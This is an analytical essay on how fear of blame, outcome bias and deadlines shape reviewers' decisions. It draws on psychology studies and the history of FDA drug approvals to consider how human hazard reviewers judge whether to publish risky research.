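Outcome bias affects people who judge a decision after learning its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 medical cases to judge. In one, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

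Students rated the decision higher after a success in 44 per cent of the matched pairs of cases and higher after a failure in 9 per cent. They gave equal ratings in the rest, and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether results should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death (effect size 1.10). When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90 (effect size 0.77). Participants rated the two decisions about the same after a success, but rated the physician's lower after a death. If people judge everyone who takes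 risks on behalf of others this way, hazard reviewers can expect similarly harsh judgment after a bad outcome.

Only 44 people said results should not count, and even they showed a bias, with an effect of 0.64. Most of the others thought results should count, so telling managers about outcome bias may not persuade them they are making a mistake. But the average verdict on the physician was still slightly favourable after a death. The experiment also had no group that judged the decision without learning the result, so the gap could come from extra credit for success as well as extra blame for failure, and a hazard reviewer seldom gets credit for success.

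Judging a decision by its result can be reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that if we don't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. They removed this reason for relying on the result by telling the students the probabilities. A manager who investigates a misused paper will rarely have a probability to consult unless the reviewer wrote one down at the time. The manager is also open to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how likely it had looked beforehand.

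In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, participants learned what would have happened if the decision-maker had chosen differently. In one case, a man took a certain $200 over an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 9.3 on average if they learned that he would have won the gamble, and 15.1 if they learned that he would have lost it. Across all such pairs, the result of the option not chosen shifted ratings by about 5 points, compared with about 10 for the result of the option chosen.

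People hold a missed opportunity against a decision-maker when they know about it. Baron and Hershey note that in medicine they usually cannot know. The same is true of a refused paper. Outcome bias can therefore strongly affect how people judge an approval that turns out badly, but it hardly affects how they judge a refusal, even one that deprived the public of a large benefit. This would give a reviewer a reason to refuse even if nobody thought that harm by acting was worse than harm by not acting.

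### How often managers protect themselves

Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, asked 950 managers in a large German public administration about defensive decisions, in which managers protect themselves instead of choosing what they think best for the organisation. Each manager reported how many of their ten most important decisions in the past 12 months "had a defensive component". The average was 2.5. Four in five managers admitted to at least one, and 17 per cent to at least five. Defensive decisions were common at every level of the hierarchy.

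The managers were reporting on themselves, and people may understate such things even in an anonymous survey. Artinger and colleagues also relied on managers to forward the invitation to their subordinates. They suspect that some with more to hide did not, and so consider their estimate conservative. I am less sure. The question began by telling managers that defensive decisions are frequent, which may have made them more willing to report some. A decision can also have a defensive component without self-protection having determined it. And the administration has about 20,000 managers, of whom perhaps 1,500 to 2,700 received the invitation, so those who answered may have been unusually interested in the subject.

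Managers reported fewer defensive decisions if their team treated failure as something to learn from instead of looking for a culprit. This correlation, −0.31, was the strongest for any attitude in the survey. Managers who spoke up to their own superiors also reported somewhat fewer, with a correlation of −0.15. Both links remained after the researchers allowed for age, rank, job satisfaction and several other factors, but all these factors together explained only about 13 per cent of the variation. The answers came from a single questionnaire, so an unhappy manager might have described both the team and the decisions negatively. Artinger and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment would be needed to establish causation.

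Of the managers' 298 usable examples, 35 per cent were about avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and 19 per cent were about giving in to superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague despite expecting that person to damage the team, and reported that some services then stalled for 16 months. Another, under pressure from above, hired an internal candidate over a better one from outside. Few managers worried much about legal consequences.

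So these managers were mostly protecting themselves from trouble at work, rarely from public scandal. For a hazard reviewer, that trouble would often come from an author whose paper was refused, so self-protection could mean approving the paper. Artinger and colleagues likewise warn against equating defensiveness with caution. They give the example of an investment manager who thinks an asset is overpriced but buys it because everyone else is buying. The survey is good evidence that self-protection is common in one large bureaucracy, but it cannot show whether self-protection makes reviewers too strict or too lax.

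AI companies may differ from a German public administration. The Max Planck Society's press release about the survey, *Play it safe!* (2019), mentions preliminary findings that defensive decisions are even more common in private companies, but gives no figures.

### Answering for results or for reasoning

Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers would make better decisions if they knew they had to justify them. Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, reviewed research on accountability and concluded that it sometimes reduces bias, sometimes has no effect and sometimes increases it.

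Accountability can worsen judgment by giving irrelevant information more weight. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked people to make predictions from useful information, either alone or mixed with useless details. The useless details made predictions less extreme, especially among people who expected to justify them. A hazard reviewer who expects to defend a decision might similarly let a harmless detail soften a real warning.

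Accountability can also encourage people to say what their audience wants to hear. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested a model which predicts that people who know their audience's views, and have not already committed to a position, will give an acceptable answer with little thought. Under this model, a reviewer would refuse a paper if their manager dreaded bad publicity and approve it if the manager wanted more papers.

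Accountability may make it harder for reviewers to agree when they answer to different people. *Do the Right Thing*, which describes an experiment simulating an advertising meeting, argues that managers who must justify themselves tend to favour the way of deciding that their own part of the organisation prefers. In an advertising agency, researchers favour analysis and creative staff favour empathy and personal judgment. If members of a hazard review panel had to justify themselves, a scientist might insist on technical evidence of misuse and a communications officer on imagining the headlines.

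The effects of accountability also depend on whether people answer for their results or for the quality of their reasoning. Most psychologists have preferred accountability for reasoning, because in earlier laboratory studies people who answered for results thought in less complex ways and were more likely to stick with failing investments. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, found that accountability for results worked better over a longer period. More than a thousand people spent ten months forecasting world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, for how well they followed forecasting guidelines, for both, or for neither.

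Forecasters who were held accountable were more accurate than those who were not. Those judged on accuracy made more accurate forecasts than those judged on their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters judged on their reasoning were better at sharing knowledge that improved other people's forecasts. Those judged on both were more accurate than those judged only on reasoning, and shared knowledge better than those judged only on accuracy.

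Chang and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies missed the benefits of accountability for results because most lasted a single session and used stable tasks with known answers, so people had little chance to learn from their mistakes. They also admit that any comparison between accountability for results and accountability for reasoning depends on the versions tested, since better guidelines might have helped the forecasters who answered for their reasoning.

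The forecasters eventually learned what had happened, and guessing too high hurt their accuracy just as guessing too low did. Hazard reviewers rarely learn what a refused paper would have done, so judging them only by results would favour refusal. If reviewers write down their reasoning, managers can judge it as easily for a refusal as for an approval. But reviewers may follow the approved procedure without thinking. Chang and colleagues describe such conformity as politically prudent, because people can say afterwards that they did everything best practice required.

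Managers could still hold reviewers accountable for some judgments without releasing the paper. A reviewer who refuses a paper could estimate the chance that another group will publish the same method within a year, and a manager could check a year later whether one had. Over enough papers, this would show how well the reviewer predicts independent publication, which is one part of the case for refusal, but not whether the method would have done any harm.

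## Drug regulators: the evidence that blame causes delay

Drug regulators make decisions much like a hazard reviewer's, and unlike the decisions in vignette studies, theirs affect real patients and careers. Economists and doctors have argued since the early 1970s about whether fear of blame makes these officials slow. Most of the argument is about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it.

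### How the drug-lag argument arose

Until 1962, a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. According to a 1977 article in the Cato Institute's archive, officials could consider effectiveness when they judged the safety of a lifesaving drug, but could not demand evidence of it. Then thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women in Europe took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects. The FDA had never approved it, but the disaster helped bring about the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which required companies to prove in well-controlled trials that a drug worked and gave the FDA control over tests on people.

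Many new drugs then reached patients in Britain before patients in the United States, a delay that critics called the drug lag. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the two countries. The president of the drug manufacturers' association summarised his findings at a hearing in August 1974, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974). Wardell found that British doctors had the better choice of new drugs most of the time in the ten years to 1971, and that many of the extra drugs were important. His latest paper at the time of the hearing found that the gap was narrowing but still significant.

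Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, estimated the effect of the amendments in a 1973 paper and a 1974 book. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act*, he found that the amendments cut the number of new drugs each year by about 60 per cent and delayed their marketing by two years or more.

The FDA's own figures are the main reason to doubt that the amendments caused the whole decline. The number of new drugs began to fall in the late 1950s. A list the agency gave the Senate, which includes new salts of older drugs, has about 75 products for 1959, about 40 for 1961 and only 13 for 1963. The number then partly recovered. More than half of the fall came before Congress acted. England, France and Germany also approved fewer new drugs during the 1960s. The FDA added that the fall was much steeper among drugs with little or no advantage over existing ones,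 and that useful drugs had arrived at a fairly constant rate since the mid-1950s. But FDA staff had done most of the rating of drugs' usefulness themselves, and called it tentative. The agency also conceded that the slowdown was somewhat greater in the United States than in other advanced countries. The amendments probably caused part of the decline, but a simple comparison of the years before and after 1962 would exaggerate their share.

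Counting missing drugs has problems too. The FDA found 590 drugs that were on sale in at least one of five other countries but not in the United States. England had only 32 per cent of them, and no country had more than 48 per cent, so patients in all five countries also lacked many drugs that were sold elsewhere. Wardell and the market analyst Paul de Haen had each listed the missing drugs they thought important. The two lists contained 184 drugs between them, and only 26 appeared on both.

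### What Commissioner Schmidt was complaining about

The critics' favourite quotation comes from Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA from 1973 to 1976. He said he could not find one case in the agency's history of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count. Writers mostly repeat it second-hand and usually trace it to a speech at the National Press Club in Washington on 29 October 1974. The FDA's short biography of Schmidt confirms that Congress held frequent hearings during his term.

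Schmidt had testified at the Senate hearing about ten weeks before that speech, and the transcript only partly supports him. Senate staff had told the FDA that the hearing would be about drug lag. The chairman, Edward Kennedy, opened by citing critics who thought the agency's slowness deprived Americans of treatments, so Congress was at least asking about delay. But Kennedy's staff had also subpoenaed eleven current and former FDA employees, most of them medical reviewers, who accused their superiors of favouring the industry. Schmidt put aside his prepared statement on drug lag to answer their accusations.

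The employees described pressure to approve drugs. They said their superiors harassed them for opposing drugs and transferred them to work outside their fields. According to Kennedy, they also said that nobody had ever overturned their approvals, and that superiors questioned their judgment only when they refused a drug. Schmidt denied any double standard, but said that turning down a petition to the government deserved special care. His head of drugs, Richard Crout, said approvals and refusals had gone through the same process for at least two years. Crout admitted that in the 1960s only the commissioner could sign an approval, while junior officials could refuse a drug, so companies often appealed refusals to the commissioner.

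If both accounts are right, a commissioner risked trouble in Congress for approving a drug, while a reviewer risked trouble at work for refusing one. Schmidt's remark is therefore good evidence about the agency's leaders but weaker evidence about its reviewers. Even the leaders could face criticism from both sides at once. Schmidt complained that a cardiologist had attacked the FDA in a medical journal for keeping propranolol, a heart drug, from patients with high blood pressure. About a week later, witnesses in the Senate attacked the agency for approving the same drug for angina. An advisory committee had backed that use four to one, and the dissenter was among the witnesses.

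### From blame to unseen deaths

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* sets out the full argument that critics build on remarks like Schmidt's. It argues that if a new drug kills a child, reporters interview the grieving parents and the officials who approved it may lose their reputations. If a child dies for lack of a drug that the FDA has not yet approved, the parents may never learn that the drug exists. On this account, officials respond by demanding more evidence than a fair weighing of the two risks would require, so good drugs arrive late and patients die without anyone blaming the delay. Each of these claims could be true even if the next were false.

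There is good evidence that Congress and the press punish wrongful releases. In 1976 the FDA approved a swine flu vaccine that turned out to temporarily paralyse a small number of patients. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, recalls in an article for the Hoover Institution that Congress, television and newspapers then harshly criticised both the manufacturers and the regulators. But drug companies also blame the FDA for refusals, because they know exactly what a refusal costs them and can challenge the FDA's reasons in court. Public Citizen, a consumer group, has recommended protecting the FDA's medical officers from inappropriate pressure by industry, Congress and their own senior staff, because it was concerned that such pressure weakened the standards for approval.

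Miller also tells the best-known story of an official responding to the threat of blame. In the early 1980s, he led the team that reviewed gene-spliced human insulin. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. According to Miller's account in the same Hoover Institution article, his supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because such a fast approval would look bad if the drug later caused harm. While the supervisor was on holiday, Miller persuaded the supervisor's boss to sign, even though the boss presumably had more to lose. Miller told the story while campaigning for reform, and one approval cannot show how common such fear was.

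In *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (2014), the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser recall asking a class of FDA officials they were training in decision analysis why they would not base decisions on estimates of uncertain risks. Most answered that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide. Crout had told the Senate much the same in 1974, saying that no manager wanted another thalidomide on their conscience. But someone who dreads having maimed children might refuse a drug even if nobody would ever find out who approved it. Caution was also official policy. Schmidt's prepared statement promised that in difficult cases the agency would "knowingly err in the direction of assuring safety", and a reviewer could follow that policy without fearing for their own career.

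Fear is only one possible cause of slow approvals. In his statement, Schmidt also mentions badly designed trials, long disputes with companies over the wording of labels, and poor management at the agency. Review times later fell without any obvious fall in the blame for harmful drugs. After Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and gave it target dates, the median time to approval for standard drugs fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003. If the money and deadlines caused this drop, staffing and priorities probably explain a good part of the earlier delay. But the targets may also have changed who got the blame, because officials could now be faulted for missing them.

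The final claim, that many patients die unseen, is plausible but hard to measure. The manufacturers' president told the Senate that a one-year delay in polio vaccines or blood-pressure drugs would probably have killed more people than all the accidents with experimental drugs in America in a century. He gave no calculation. Making one would require knowing how many people would have taken the drug, how long they waited, and how much better it was than what they took in the meantime. The two sides disputed how much better the drugs were. In 1974 the FDA said that salmon calcitonin, for Paget's disease of bone, was the only missing drug that was a breakthrough without an equally good American alternative. The agency was judging its own record, but it admitted that some other missing drugs were more convenient or had a better balance of benefit and risk.

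Deaths caused by an approval can also go unnoticed. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* treats the approval of a bad drug as an error that corrects itself, because victims complain and doctors notice. Schmidt's statement contains a counterexample, diethylstilbestrol (DES). In the 1940s and 1950s, doctors gave it to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, although no good trial had shown that it worked. It didn't work, and in 1971 the physician Arthur Herbst showed that it had greatly increased the rate of vaginal cancer in the women's daughters. The harm appeared 15 to 20 years after the treatment, in people who had never taken the drug themselves. A reviewer can expect little blame for either approving or rejecting a drug with harms like these.

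### How strict the test should be

To judge whether the FDA is too slow or too strict, we need to know how strict it should be. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015; later version with Leah Isakov) calculated this for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States.

They compare their results with the conventional significance level of 2.5 per cent, which is the chance that a drug with no effect passes the trial by luck. A lower level keeps out more useless drugs, but it also rejects more good ones unless the trial is larger, and a larger trial makes patients wait longer for a good drug. They choose the significance level and trial size together to minimise the expected harm from wrong approvals, wrong rejections and delay.

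Suppose N people have the disease and n patients enter each arm of the trial, one arm receiving the drug and the other a placebo or the existing treatment. Let α be the chance that a useless drug passes and β the chance that a good drug fails. A useless drug costs each person who takes it c₁ in side effects, and the rejection of a good drug costs each patient c₂. If the drug is as likely to be good as useless, the expected cost is

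½ [N c₁ α + N c₂ β + n c₁ + γ n N c₂].

The first two terms are the losses from approving a useless drug and rejecting a good one. The third is the harm to people who take a useless drug during the trial. The last is the loss from keeping a good drug from everyone during recruitment. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ at 0.00004.

They set c₁ at 0.07 for every disease, using national data on the harm done by medical treatment. For c₂ they use the severity of the disease, on a scale where 0 is perfect health and 1 is death. To calculate severity, they add the disease's yearly deaths to the years that patients live with disability, weighted by how bad the disability is, and divide by the number of people who have the disease or die of it.

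| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Patients per arm | Best significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

Rejecting a good drug for pancreatic cancer harms each patient about ten times as much as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, where patients already have effective treatments, rejecting a good drug does slightly less harm than approving a useless one. If c₁ is the harm from approving a useless drug and c₂ is the harm from rejecting a good one, the fair threshold from the earlier model, B/(B + H), becomes c₂/(c₁ + c₂). After the trial, a fair regulator would approve a pancreatic cancer drug unless the chance that it was useless exceeded 91 per cent. For a prostate cancer drug, the limit would be 42 per cent.

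Trial size accounts for much of the difference in significance levels. Pancreatic cancer patients lose so much by waiting that their best trial is less than half the size of the one for prostate cancer, and a smaller trial separates good drugs from useless ones less reliably. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the best levels for trials of these sizes would be about 7.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. The difference in harm raises the first to 27.9 per cent and lowers the second to 1.2 per cent. In both trials, a good drug would pass about 98 times in 100.

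The best level is looser than 2.5 per cent for 20 of the 25 diseases and stricter for five common ones: chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, diabetes, chronic kidney disease, breast cancer and prostate cancer. Those five make up about three-quarters of all the cases in the analysis. The usual level therefore looks too strict for most diseases, which seems to support the critics, but too lax for most cases. Neither result fits a regulator who is equally overcautious about everything. Montazerhodjat and Lo say the conventional numbers came from other industries, particularly manufacturing. If so, we can infer little about officials' fears from the 2.5 per cent level.

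The analysis counts the full severity of a disease as the harm of rejecting a good drug, as if the drug would have cured everyone, although the modelled drug has only a small effect. This favours approval, while the assumption that every useless drug has side effects favours rejection. The comparison with 2.5 per cent may understate how strict the FDA is, because Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that the agency usually wants at least two good trials. A useless drug would pass two independent trials at that level only once in 1,600 attempts. That standard is far stricter than the best single-trial level for any of the 25 diseases, but judging whether it is too strict would require optimising both trials together in the model. The analysis does establish that whether a regulator is overcautious depends on the disease and on how much harm is assigned to each kind of mistake.

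### Aversion to uncertainty, or many audiences

Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that the FDA's caution comes from ordinary habits of mind, which fear of blame makes worse. One is omission bias, which they represent with a weight w on deaths that a treatment causes. A treatment is then acceptable only if the chance that it saves the patient is at least w times the chance that it kills them. If w is 1.5, a drug with a 10 per cent chance of killing the patient needs at least a 15 per cent chance of saving them. They think w should be 1. Zeckhauser's wife faced such a choice when she had advanced breast cancer. Her doctors disliked offering a bone marrow transplant because 4 per cent of patients died of it. When the couple pressed them, the doctors guessed that it would raise her chance of survival by 10 percentage points. She had the transplant and recovered.

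The other habit is ambiguity aversion, a preference for known risks over uncertain ones. Viscusi asked 91 American state judges to imagine running a drug company and choosing between two equally effective drugs. The old one was known to kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but scientists' opinions ranged from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new drug was probably safer, 57 per cent of the judges chose the old one. Most explained that a known risk would expose the company to less liability, so they were anticipating blame as much as disliking uncertainty.

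Viscusi and Zeckhauser think regulators should prefer the uncertain drug when the expected risks are equal, because they can learn from it. Suppose a patient needs treatment twice. One treatment works half the time. The other's success rate is uncertain, but the best guess is also half. A patient who starts with the uncertain treatment and switches if it fails can expect about 1.08 successes, compared with exactly 1 from the known treatment. The gain depends on being able to stop. A regulator can withdraw a drug, but nobody can recall a published method, so this part of the argument applies to hazard review only if the organisation releases the work in stages and can stop between them.

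The account is more persuasive about people in general than about the FDA. Viscusi and Zeckhauser say that the agency's conservatism about drug risks is "not well documented", and their closest evidence comes from environmental regulation.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, gives a rival explanation in *Reputation and Power* (2010). In his view, the FDA protects its reputation with several audiences, including Congress, companies, doctors, scientists and patients. Approving a dangerous drug damages that reputation, and the agency can't easily reverse an approval without admitting a mistake, so it has a reason to wait for more evidence. But waiting can also hurt the agency, especially when an audience can see the delay and object to it. Carpenter would therefore expect the FDA's speed to vary with who is watching, whereas a general bias against uncertainty would slow all equally uncertain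 drugs alike.

AIDS is the best-known case of patients making delay visible. On 11 October 1988, activists held a protest they called "Seize Control of the FDA". Two weeks later the agency announced a faster approval process for HIV drugs. Unlike the parents in the critics' story, the patients knew which drugs companies were testing and could say publicly that they were dying while they waited. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* calls AIDS a rare exception and adds that officials could still say they were only doing their job.

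The timing suggests that the FDA responded to blame, but some of the work had probably begun earlier, because an agency could hardly have designed a new process in two weeks. A fair regulator would also have hurried, because AIDS was deadly and patients had almost no other treatment. Montazerhodjat and Lo's level of 2.8 per cent for HIV/AIDS uses figures from 2010, when good treatments existed, and the same method would have given a much looser level in 1988. Blame for delay can therefore coincide with a better decision, but we cannot tell from this case how much blame alone influenced the officials.

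A better test would compare diseases that are equally deadly but whose patients differ in how well organised they are. Miller suspects that drugs for well-organised patients get faster reviews, and that drugs with a larger effect on public health may wait longer because nobody campaigns for them. Sympathy for one patient does not always secure access to a drug. The family of Abigail Burroughs, who had head and neck cancer, sought an experimental drug, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2007 that patients had no constitutional right to unapproved drugs. Still, a 2014 Cato Institute article describes consumers as far more knowledgeable than they were half a century earlier, with much more influence over FDA policy.

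### What carries over to research review

By the early 2010s, the American drug lag had largely disappeared. Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite a 2012 comparison by Downing and colleagues, which found that the United States was on average no longer clearly behind other countries. Half of the new drugs approved there after a 1997 reform were approved there before anywhere else, up from 28 per cent before 1992. The lag shrank even though the agency's officials still had every reason to fear another disaster like thalidomide, so blame asymmetry may push towards delay, but it evidently does not determine how long the delay will be.

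Researchers could track this change because several countries review the same drugs. If Britain approves a drug in 1970 and the United States in 1973, the lag is three years, and British patients' experience in the meantime shows whether the Americans were wise to wait. Some of the waiting did improve safety. Olson, whose work Viscusi and Zeckhauser summarise, found fewer serious adverse reactions among drugs that had been on sale abroad long before they reached America.

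The nearest equivalent for a withheld research result is its later publication by someone else. If an organisation refuses a paper and a university publishes the same method 18 months later, the refusal delayed the method by at most 18 months. An organisation that kept its refused papers on file could measure this delay for many of them. An average that covered only the results that had since appeared would be too low, because it would leave out those that are still unpublished. The unpublished ones may also be the most original papers, which nobody else was close to writing.

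The measured delay would be weaker evidence than a drug lag of whether the refusal was right. When Britain approved a drug first, researchers could compare British patients with Americans, who went without it. Once a university publishes a method, anyone in the world can read it, including people who want to misuse it, so there is no group without it to compare. The harms and benefits of publication also fall on different people. A patient with pancreatic cancer may reasonably accept a drug that will probably do nothing except cause side effects, because that patient benefits if it works. The possible victims of a published weapon design gain little from it and have not agreed to the risk, so the argument for a looser standard for drugs that treat deadly diseases does not apply to publishing the design.

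A withheld paper is also unlikely to attract protesters like the AIDS patients, who knew which drugs they were waiting for. Its author may have to disclose the result in order to alert the people who would benefit from it.

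## Evidence that reviewers approve too easily: deadlines, workload and rare hazards

The FDA's critics said its officials had little to fear from delay. That changed in 1992, when Congress tied part of the agency's money to fast decisions. Researchers have since asked whether drugs the FDA approves in a hurry do more harm.

### What the 1992 law changed

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay the FDA fees, which the agency used to hire reviewers and clear a backlog of applications. In return, it had to decide on 90 per cent of applications within 12 months, or within six for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments. In 1997, Congress cut the 12-month deadline to ten months. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, no law forces the agency to meet these deadlines, but Congress tied the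 periodic renewal of the fees to how well the agency met them. By 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent each year on reviewing new drugs.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) that anyone can see when a decision is late, and that a loss of money would quickly follow. The damage from a careless decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. But a reviewer who is short of time can also meet the deadline by rejecting the drug, which sends the work back to the company and is less risky for the agency's reputation. So it was not obvious in advance that deadlines would make the FDA laxer.

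### The rush before the deadline

The deadlines clearly affected when the FDA approved drugs. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Once the six-month limit applied, the approval rate for priority drugs still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and twelve times as high as in the eighth. Before the law, the rate had been unusually low in the sixth month. For standard drugs, the approval rate peaked in the twelfth month while the limit was 12 months, and in the tenth after Congress shortened it. It is hard to think of a medical reason for this shift.

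The effect on safety is less certain. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the first test in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008. Of 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004, 97 received approval in the last two months before the deadline. Fourteen of those 97 later left the market for safety reasons or gained a boxed warning, the most serious warning on a drug's label, compared with seven of the other 216. The odds of a serious problem were therefore about five times as high for the near-deadline drugs (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 2 to 13). CTV News listed the painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, among the near-deadline drugs.

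The FDA replied that its own database had different approval dates. Its figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among near-deadline drugs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. An FDA spokesman added that managers were allowed to miss a deadline if necessary, although they had been given that permission only that year.

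Carpenter then admitted to leaving out four or five boxed warnings, but said that the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures, which run to 2005. Serious problems followed for 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of the 226 others, or about 13 drugs and 11 drugs respectively. That would make the odds ratio about 3.4, with an interval from 1.5 to 8. The correction therefore reduced the effect by about a third.

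The 2012 paper covered 337 drugs and controlled for the disease, the company's experience, the year, priority status and the number of drugs already treating the same condition. The table compares near-deadline drugs with the rest, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Later event | Near-deadline drugs compared with others | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
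| Withdrawal for safety | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (247 drugs) | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A dosage form discontinued | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The interval for withdrawals is very wide because withdrawals are rare. The figure of 6.9 is good evidence that the risk was higher, but only a rough estimate of how much higher.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the rush does the most damage at the end of a review, when officials consult outside advisers and settle the wording of the label. FDA staff complained in a 2003 survey by government inspectors that they had too little time for these steps. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. If they are right, the FDA might have approved the same drugs even with more time, but with better warnings or safer doses.

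### Do riskier drugs simply take longer?

Near-deadline drugs could turn out worse even if nobody rushed, because officials might clear simple drugs early and argue about doubtful ones until the time runs out. But then the most doubtful drugs should miss the deadline and do worst of all. The comparison group in the 2008 study included the drugs that missed it, and only seven of the group's 216 drugs had serious problems. Carpenter and colleagues also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992, and still found more problems among the near-deadline drugs. They acknowledge that no such comparison can exclude every hidden difference between drugs.

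FDA staff reached a different conclusion. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, analysed 219 drugs submitted from late November 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. By 2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had gained boxed warnings. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, reports that closeness to the deadline predicted neither outcome. Priority drugs were 3.5 times as likely as others to gain a boxed warning, perhaps because doctors accept more risk when a disease is serious. Schick and colleagues concluded that reviewers probably could not have foreseen these problems from the data they had.

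With only 11 withdrawals, a study could easily miss a real effect. The starting date also excludes Rezulin and Baycol, two of the best-known drugs approved near a deadline, because the FDA approved them earlier in 1997. But the result is still a reason to doubt the largest estimates. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, likewise found no significant difference in boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Both findings about the law could be true, since the extra staff may have improved most reviews while the last-minute ones got worse.

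### The December surge

Regulators also hurry when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined the dates of several thousand drug approvals since 1980. If regulators spread their approvals evenly, about 8.5 per cent would fall in December. The actual share was 15 per cent in the United States and 21 per cent in the EU, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea combined. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving (only in the United States) and before Lunar New Year (only in Asia).

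Cohen and colleagues think this pattern arises because officials like to finish pending work before a break. Official targets don't explain it, because they count days from the application, not from the start of the year, and the FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September.

Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reports of adverse reactions than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. A popular drug attracts more reports even if it is safe, but in an American comparison that adjusted for how widely doctors prescribed each drug, the excess was about 40 per cent. The excess was also larger in years when an unusually high share of approvals fell in December, as we would expect if a heavy workload made reviews worse.

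The evidence from holidays is weaker. American drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving had more than twice as many adverse reports as others, which is a suspiciously large effect for one week. In the appendix, American drugs approved in the week before Lunar New Year also had about two-thirds more reports of deaths, although the FDA has no break then. Regulators approve few drugs in any single week, so one or two bad ones can produce such a result.

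Officials do not seem to save their hardest cases for December. Cohen and colleagues found that December drugs were no more chemically novel than others, and no more likely to be the first to act on a particular biological target. They also calculated when the FDA would have approved each American drug if it had taken exactly its target time. Drugs due in December had slightly fewer adverse reports than the rest, so companies do not seem to have timed risky applications to fall due in the December rush. But this estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from about 40 per cent fewer reports to 30 per cent more.

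### Why hurried officials approve

Cohen and colleagues suggest several reasons why officials who want to finish their pending applications might approve them rather than reject them. Commissioners boast about how many drugs they have approved, and journalists compare agencies by the same number. Companies and patients object to a rejection at once, while the harm from an approval may take years to emerge. About 60 per cent of applications succeed, so approval may come to seem normal.

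This explanation fits the earlier models of one-sided complaints and is compatible with Commissioner Schmidt's fear of congressional hearings. Officials might lose their careers over a disaster, but any given approval is unlikely to lead to a disaster, whereas delay will almost certainly mean a missed target and an angry company. Officials may therefore be too cautious during most of a review and too hasty at the end.

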